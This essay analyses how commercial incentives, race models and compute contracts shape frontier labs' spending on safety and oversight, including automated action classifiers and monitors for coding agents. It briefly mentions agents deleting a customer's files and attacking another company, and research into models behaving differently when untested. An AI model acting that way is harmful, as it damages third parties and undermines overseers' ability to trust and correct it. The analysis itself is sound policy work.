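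GPT-4.5 showed the limits of relying on pretraining. It performed about as well as its compute predicted, but it was not the best model for the work customers wanted. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In his view, this was a disaster for OpenAI.

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the methods behind reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold with no loss of performance, though the saving varies by benchmark. In its illustration,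 a lab could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, inferring from outside the company, thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because this would have taken more experiments and more training data while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Competition therefore probably led OpenAI to choose a smaller training run that would improve its product sooner, which complicates the claim that competition pushes labs towards scale.

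The change does not mean that labs have lost interest in scale. OpenAI's total research compute kept rising while its final training run shrank, and Epoch AI expected that reduction to be temporary. By one estimate, labs were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon use as much compute as pretraining. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

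The reasons for scaling have become less straightforward, though. Hoffmann's formula does not cover reinforcement learning, which depends on how well a lab designs the tasks, graders and software environments where a model trains. Building such an environment is partly system design. An engineer who gives an agent tools and a sandbox for training does much the same work as one who prepares it for customers, except that the training environment has to produce a score.

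Customers' use of models is also growing quickly. *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports on a conference where Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described this growth. Box's first AI feature used about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task, while its latest agents may use one to five million, at least fifty times as many. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the same event that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. Labs that expect such a shortage have a commercial reason to acquire compute even if they plan no larger training runs.

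### Harnesses that earn money

Labs also invest in the software around the model when customers will pay for it. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice the rate at the start of January, according to the company's funding announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* gives Anthropic's total annual rate at that time as $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it.

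Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates annual revenue at about $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex in January 2026 and $2 billion for Cursor, a competing coding tool. Sacra researches private companies, and its estimates are old by the industry's standards. Its *Anthropic* cites Anthropic's prospectus, which reports revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Claude Code's share may have changed a great deal since February.

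Revenue doesn't show how much the labs spend on their harnesses, and there is less evidence on spending. Constellation Research reports that Anthropic planned to use the $30 billion it raised in February for research, product development and infrastructure, but doesn't give the split. The company's engineers do describe sustained work on harnesses. Anthropic started tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, and it does similar work before each launch. In its hosted agent service, engineers separated the harness from the sandbox, which cut the typical wait for a first response by roughly 60%.

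Putting the model first makes commercial sense. Epoch AI notes that open models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier in less than a year. A company therefore has to keep producing better models or offer something else of value, such as better integration with its customers' software. Anthropic and OpenAI do both with Claude Code and Codex, so the common claim that labs neglect everything around the model is wrong in its simple form.

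### Usefulness and oversight

A harness can help users finish their work, help someone oversee the agent, or both. Helping users finish their work increases sales much more reliably than helping with oversight. Wu told Willison that Anthropic releases new features to the public only if enough of its employees use them and keep using them. She was describing product features in general, and safeguards may follow different rules. But a test based on continued use favours features that save people time over features that interrupt them.

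An oversight feature can pass such a test if users like it. Claude Code still has a special tool for editing files because it allows each change to be shown on a clear approval screen, which new users appreciate. Wu thought the team could probably remove the tool for people who use the automated classifier.

The classifier is the best counterexample to the idea that labs underfund oversight. It blocks dangerous actions and spares users many approval prompts. Anthropic has built thousands of tests for it and hired outside specialists to attack it. The classifier also makes Claude Tag possible, an agent in the messaging service Slack that produces 65% of the code changes merged by Anthropic's product engineers. Without an automated check, people would have to approve many of Claude Tag's actions or accept much more risk.

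Businesses will also pay for controls that protect their own data, such as Anthropic's system for letting an agent use a password without seeing it. It is less clear that they will pay for safeguards that slow an agent down, take up staff time, or mainly protect people who are not customers. Wu's team wants to eliminate the need for people to review code changes, although code owners still check the most critical ones. It has done this carefully, gradually replacing human review in parts of the code where the automated reviewer was catching every problem, but the commercial reward comes from removing the human reviewer.

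A monitor that stopped an agent for ten minutes while someone checked a suspicious command would probably lose users, even if it prevented one serious accident a year.

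## What does economic theory predict about safety spending in a race?

Economic theory gives two main reasons why a profit-seeking lab might spend too little on safety. First, buyers can judge a model's capability much more easily than how well the lab monitors it, so the lab earns more from capability. Second, much of the harm from an accident is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the decision-makers. A race between labs can make both problems worse, although in some economic models competition leads companies to spend more on safety.

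### Work that buyers rarely notice

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity.

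An imaginary lab with 100 engineers has the same problem. An engineer who works on benchmark scores creates 1 unit of value and earns the lab 1 unit. An engineer who works on monitoring creates 2 units, but buyers notice the monitoring only one time in five, so the lab earns 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The lab therefore puts all 100 engineers on benchmarks and creates 100 units of value, when putting them all on monitoring would have created 200.

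This is too extreme, because the first few engineers on a task usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose the total value is √B + 2√M, with B engineers on benchmarks and M on monitoring. The best division is then 20 on benchmarks and 80 on monitoring. The lab's revenue follows √B + 0.4√M, which is highest with about 86 on benchmarks and 14 on monitoring. That division leaves total value a quarter below its maximum. If buyers noticed the monitoring half the time, the lab would divide its engineers equally, and total value would be only about 5% below its maximum. Even a fairly unreliable way of showing buyers what a lab does could therefore help a great deal.

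If an employer can't measure the second task, Holmström and Milgrom suggest that it may be best to weaken the reward for the first. In the example, if benchmark gains also earned the lab only a fifth of their value, it would go back to 20 and 80. A lab's managers can do something like this by not tying promotions to scores, but they can't change what buyers pay for. The remedy also works only if people still do both tasks without strong rewards. If progress on one task makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task can increase work on both.

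### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's basic problem has no rivals. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

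A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

If the n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

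With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the probability to 80%. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the cut hurts the team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals. A larger μ makes the race safer because the result then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

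The result changes if all the teams know each other's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then that same amount. If the leader wins, the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the runner-up if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without being overtaken. With two teams and the same values as before, the average lead is 1/3, so average safety falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team with a big lead can be very careful, but close races are more common. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes this effect of information as surprising.

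*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race on human participants and found that falling behind led them to develop unsafely. This fits the model, in which the runner-up has the most to gain from taking risks, though people in an experiment have much less at stake than a lab does.

### A model provider and its business customers

A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Most deployment accidents are more like this than like the end of a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of harm in a market where one provider sells a model to several competing firms.

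The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much extra safety training to do itself, and finally chooses how much to sell. The firms bear all the direct costs of accidents, so the provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy gets similar results in an extension that makes the provider liable.

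The provider's training helps every firm, but each firm's own data suits its task better. Tsoy writes a firm's effective level of safety training as k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own training, n is the provider's, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training transfers to the firm's task.

The provider may underinvest because it has to share the benefit with the firms when they negotiate fees. If it charges subscriptions and the firms also do some training, it invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both 1/2, it invests a quarter of that amount. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

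In this example the firms make up the whole difference, so the product customers use is no less safe. But they duplicate work, because ten travel agencies each pay for training the provider could have done once. Total safety can fall short when it would be best for the provider to do all the training. This complicates the argument that labs should put safety into the model because it then reaches every product. The model may well be the cheapest place for it, but a lab that collects only part of the benefit will still do too little.

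Competition leads each firm to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer firm has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. However, competition also lowers each firm's profits, and with them the return on safety, so adding competitors can reduce total investment in safety.

Tsoy's results concern harms that extra training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. They leave out catastrophes, and they don't cover sandboxes, permissions or incident response.

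### More rivals and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) returns to the race for a single prize. In the model, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

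If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to lead to catastrophe once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she is a professor, that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

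Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. They raise the probability of catastrophe when there are many competitors and lower it when there are few enough, because each firm then has room to spend more on safety as well as speed. In an industry with few firms, a limit on computing power can therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

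It is hard to tell which case describes the real industry, because that depends on whether the labs' expected payoff from AGI is positive. The expected payoff depends on the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

### How strong would the prize have to be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing: each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others, and each wants to win a commercial prize. The paper models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5% of compute, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the payoffs of all three.

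A slower race gives safety researchers more time, so in Gan's main case each month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A reduction of 0.01, or 1%, is worth roughly one percentage point of catastrophe probability when the danger is small. If a common rule bound every lab, the labs would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts the month only if the cut is at least

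N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each lab ignores the losses its speed imposes on the others. The second comes from the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would under a common rule.

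In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 6% is an output of the model, in which labs under the common rule put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, almost a complete halt. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe in the race instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

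Gan also set κ so that racing labs would choose to put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain that choice, given the other assumptions, but it can't show that the prize causes real labs to favour research. Gan attributes 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule to the prize when the starting probability is 75%, but only 44% when it is 25%.

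More safety spending doesn't by itself slow the race. In the main case, if every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if the labs also faced a common limit on research.

The response is so extreme partly because the labs' payoffs leave out revenue from customers, so labs lose nothing by taking compute from customers. A real lab would lose a great deal of revenue by doing that. Gan may be right about the direction of the response, but his model probably exaggerates how easily a lab could speed up by taking compute from customers.

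### Should customers or capability research pay?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where a regulator should find compute for more safety research. The model has one lab, which obeys the regulator and starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months. In the main case, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service.

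Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays new capabilities, while moving it from customers does not change when they arrive. The delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs the danger at each stage. In the main case the extra time matters more, so compute taken from capability research reduces hazard about 25% more than compute taken from customers.

However, delay also costs customers something. They wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff is over. How much they lose depends on whether they could use that compute. Gan's figures for one extra percentage point of safety compute, starting from a safety share of 14.8%, are:

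| | Taken from customers | Taken from research, if customers could use all the freed compute | Taken from research, if customers couldn't use more than their original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Customer services lost (index) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Cut per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The compute for safety should come only from customer services if customers could use all the freed compute immediately, because each unit of lost services then yields more safety. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research as well. The threshold is the point where customers would receive 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff.

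If customers bear the cost, devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety lowers the model's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Spending more of that safety compute early lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers. This works better because early safety research protects every later stage, and customers lose less while compute is scarcer and AI models are weaker. If the starting probability is 25%, the early-spending plan lowers it to about 14%. These model results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works.

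Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research depends heavily on the inputs to the calculation. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it should supply the extra even if customers could use all the available compute, because a small cut to research then causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But he acknowledges that research may have taken less than 64%, because the other 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use.

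The value that customers place on extra services matters even more. If that value falls faster than Gan assumes as customers get more services, the threshold rises from 63.5% to 240%, so research should always pay. If it falls more slowly, the threshold drops to 43%, and customers should pay even when they couldn't use the freed compute.

### Can buyers observe safety?

The example of the 100 engineers depends on buyers rarely noticing monitoring, whereas firms in Tsoy's model know how likely accidents are and negotiate fees accordingly. Real buyers are somewhere in between, and what they can see depends on the safeguard. A company that buys a coding agent can test whether the sandbox blocks network access and compare published results on prompt injection. It can't easily check how a lab monitors its own agents during training, or how quickly the lab's staff respond to an alert at night.

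This difference makes the multitask argument's prediction more specific than that of the race models. The race models treat safety as a single quantity, so they can't predict whether a lab will neglect the model's behaviour or the safeguards around it. The multitask argument predicts that labs will underinvest in either kind of work where buyers can't see it. A permission prompt that users see every day should be less neglected than an internal monitor, and refusal training that outsiders can test should be less neglected than research into whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

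### Does safety work improve the product?

In the race models, labs trade safety against speed. If safety work also makes a product more useful, as with Claude Code's automated classifier, a lab has a commercial reason to do it even when nobody pays for safety itself. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful.

Gan's allocation paper shows that this overlap matters for policy. He considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, and the regulator must choose a fixed division of compute before knowing which is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. Including versions where it does raises that maximum to 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed compute. If safety work also speeds up progress, the lab loses less by doing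 it, and a regulator who knew this would require more of it.

Labs have less incentive to pay for safety work when the benefits spread to competitors. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that labs will do too little safety research because its costs are large and come early, while rivals can use many of the results for free. This applies more to published methods than to a well-run response team, which a competitor can't copy by reading a paper.

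### Who bears the damage?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it affects all firms equally. In the race game of *To regulate or not* (2019), only a participant who ignores safety risks a disaster, and if one happens, that participant loses its own winnings. It has a much better reason to be careful, because its gamble doesn't endanger its rivals.

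Neither assumption fits all accidents in deployment. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain, sue or switch to another provider. If agents attack another company, as in the Hugging Face incident, the victim may never have bought anything from the lab. Trout finds that market pressure works alongside legal liability for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's buyers, but does much less to prevent catastrophes that harm other people. He works at a company that insures AI risks and would benefit from policies he recommends, but the distinction is sound.

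Even a lab that is fully liable for the damage it causes can't pay more than it owns, a problem lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the lab's owners can expect to lose only $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would benefit society but lose money for the owners. The lab would therefore underspend on safety even if it had no competitors.

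Gan's race model leaves out harm to people outside the industry. His common rule is the one that would be best for the labs, and a government that also counted the public's losses would usually want more caution.

### What the models imply for policy

In the race models, having fewer competitors improves safety. In Gan's main case, two labs would put 11% of their compute into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four the maximum of 95%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms while supporting those that remain. In Tsoy's market, however, competition between the firms that use an AI model gives each of them a reason to invest more in safety. A government could act on both results by discouraging new entrants at the frontier while encouraging competition among the businesses that use frontier models.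 The race models also leave out the usual harms of market concentration, such as higher prices.

There is a sharper disagreement about how much labs should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that they should know less. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can watch each other over time. Each can keep to a slow pace as long as everything it observes suggests that the other is doing the same, and otherwise go to full speed. Such an agreement depends on information, and Gan reports from related research that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain. Sharing information is therefore more likely to help if labs have already agreed on a pace, and more likely to hurt if they haven't.

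In two economic models, a promise of caution by a single lab has some value, but a binding rule on all labs has much more. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly. If one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

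Gan therefore favours a common limit on research compute. He concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. His other solution is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so that nobody can get ahead. He acknowledges that publication is slower and less complete in practice, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a public AGI project that puts safety before speed, which could make private labs more cautious.

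Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard, either for the provider's model or for the products built on it, never reduces total safety investment in the model. But if the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also increase investment but lower profits. Subsidies avoid lowering profits at the taxpayer's expense, and a subsidy to the provider could partly make up for the firms' failure to fund safety jointly. These results all assume perfect enforcement, which is much more plausible for rules about a chatbot's error rate than for rules about a lab's internal monitoring.

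For larger accidents, *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that the race will stop only if labs bear the cost of ruin, and it calculates how much liability that would take. But a company cannot pay more than it has, however large its liability. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised insurer jointly owned by the large labs. He would not let a lab meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, since the lab would then be insuring itself.

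## How do investors and computing contracts shape what labs build?

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had agreed to spend about $900 billion on computing capacity and related infrastructure, while its annualised revenue was below $70 billion. Investors have so far provided only a fraction of that sum. Most of the rest has to come from customers, and Anthropic tells investors that customers spend more when it releases new models. The contracts therefore give the company an incentive to build its next model even if no investor asks for one, though they leave it more room for caution than their size suggests.

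### Capital and contracts

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus passages quoted by the blogger thezvi. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised another $81 billion, a record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The listing proceeds and the June holdings total about $213 billion, less than a quarter of what the company has agreed to spend.

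Most of the big contracts are compute commitments, which oblige a lab to buy capacity for years ahead, often even if the lab doesn't use it. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Amazon's contract has similar terms, and Anthropic can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Indian Express reports that, under the public prospectus, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion.

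Anthropic signs contracts so early because it expects the supply of compute to limit its growth more than demand for AI will. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Buying too little in advance is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. According to the German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), the company gives this as the main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million.

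Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Google and Amazon own shares, and the chip company AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply capacity worth more than $20 billion. AMD gains as both a seller and a shareholder when Anthropic spends money on AMD's chips, while a larger incident-response team would bring it no sales. This overlap is the clearest sign that the funding favours compute. But the reported terms fix how much Anthropic pays and leave it to decide whether to use the chips to train models, serve customers or test safeguards.

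### Why the totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments ranged from about $450 billion to $807 billion, partly because the company blacked out the total in the first public version of its prospectus, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. Reporters had to add up the contracts themselves, and they included different ones.

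The lowest figure, from the Wall Street Journal, covers cloud computing agreements in a draft of the prospectus. Reuters counted six partners in an earlier draft and arrived at $518 billion: $161.2 billion in equipment leases linked to the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up 80% of the total, the same share that Reuters describes as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

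The $807 billion figure is a maximum that includes agreements whose cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver, as well as some that Anthropic can leave. The Indian Express credits the figure to the New York Times, while IBTimes UK credits it to MarketWatch. By October the xAI agreements, now with the SpaceX subsidiary SpaceXAI, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Fortune instead counted $417 billion in agreements and another $125 billion to $150 billion in reserved capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

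Anthropic later published its own total, which an amended prospectus put at $895.4 billion on 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed sums. The highest press estimate was therefore too low, but the company's total still doesn't show how much of this spending it could avoid.

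About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates a similar $103 billion a year for the five largest deals alone, once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the price of the SpaceXAI contract at about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or $37 billion a year, which would be a large share of the total. Anthropic can cancel that contract, which gives it a good deal of flexibility if demand is lower than expected.

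### From contracts to the next model

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs were 55% of its revenue. If that ratio held, a compute bill of $103 billion a year would require annual revenue of about $187 billion, nearly three times the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's owners were already counting on similar revenue. They hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to the Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* from Dagens PS.

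Anthropic states in its draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's claim that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Usage matters because about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Some large customers have agreed to minimum payments. Others can cut their spending at any time, while Anthropic's own costs stay largely fixed.

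More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers switch to the latest version and would otherwise have kept using the old one, so that figure overstates how much revenue Anthropic would lose without new models. But those customers might not have kept paying the old price. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

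On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic took nearly two thirds of the spending. This suggests that developers send routine work to cheap models and pay high prices for the hardest tasks. If so, a lab that falls behind would lose its most profitable work first.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to its models being weaker relative to OpenAI's. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, only in September, growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, and Anthropic says it has consistently had too little compute to meet demand.

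Safety work can interrupt this cycle because it competes with model development for compute, money and researchers, as Anthropic admits. Anthropic adds in its public prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains in capability compared with rivals that don't adopt them. Wharton School professor David Hsu told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

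Money is probably the least scarce of these resources. If an extra safety employee cost $1 million a year, a thousand of them would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. Chips, experienced researchers and time before a launch are much harder to get. Any shortage of people who write permission rules or answer alerts is therefore unlikely to be caused by a lack of cash, though managers may be reluctant to spend it on work that brings in no revenue.

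The contracts also don't always favour models over deployment. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, so it can use the same capacity to train a model, serve customers or check an agent's actions. Because most customers pay by usage, an agent that can safely work for hours without supervision earns more than one that keeps stopping for approval. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to pay for safeguards like Claude Code's automated classifier.

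### What would a six-week delay cost?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Anthropic's recent revenue growth provides a starting point for a rough estimate of the delay's cost. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third (Anthropic's initial figure was $16.8 billion). If the growth was spread evenly over the 13 weeks between the midpoints of the two quarters, weekly revenue rose by about $32 million each week.

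Suppose that new models account for a share s of this growth, and that a delay removes that share for six weeks. Growth then returns to its old pace, but weekly revenue stays below its earlier path until Anthropic catches up, T weeks after the delay began. The lost revenue is

$32 million × s × 6 × (T − 3)

where the 3 allows for the gap opening gradually over the first six weeks.

| Share of growth that depends on new models | Catches up after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
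|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.4bn |
| 50% | $1.0bn | $2.2bn | $4.7bn |
| 80% | $1.5bn | $3.5bn | $7.5bn |

A middle estimate of the lost revenue is $2.2 billion, or less than two weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It assumes that half of the growth depends on new models and that catching up takes six months, roughly how long it takes newer models to replace older ones in Anthropic's sales. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the loss before research and other costs would be closer to $1.5 billion.

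Anthropic would keep paying for compute if it delayed a training run by six weeks. It spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or about $4.6 billion in six weeks. If it had reserved a tenth of that for the postponed run and the chips sat idle, it would waste just under $0.5 billion.

But the chips could serve customers instead of standing idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it could sell the reserved capacity at that rate, it would earn about $3 billion, more than the middle estimate of its losses. Additional sales would probably bring in less than the average, and the capacity might not suit customers' work. Still, a short delay could cost very little for a lab with more demand than compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar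 Market Debut To November*, some of Anthropic's existing investors expected that slower releases would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for its current systems was strong.

The estimate leaves out the risk of losing customers to a rival. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21% of third-quarter revenue, an average of roughly $0.7 billion each. Losing one of them for a year would cost about $2.8 billion, more than the middle estimate for the delay. A delay to pretraining would also not affect sales until the model was due for release, when revenue and weekly growth may be much larger.

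Valuations can fall much further than revenue. Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. That $500 billion drop is more than 200 times the middle estimate of what a six-week delay would cost. Technology shares were falling worldwide at the time, so Anthropic's figures explain only part of the drop. But Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that labs face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. Executives who worry about their valuation have more to fear from signs of slower growth than from a few weeks of lost sales.

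### Customers and founders as a counterweight

Amodei has argued that safety and commercial success go together. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites his claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that lets an agent into its systems, for example, has a lot to lose from one bad action. Anthropic has reason to care what businesses want, since more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over a year.

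Anthropic is less confident in its prospectus than Amodei is. It writes that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Customers can move quickly when a rival offers a better model. According to Ramp spending data cited in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of businesses' AI spending, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. These figures compare two models rather than the two companies' total sales, but they show how much business a company can win soon after releasing a model.

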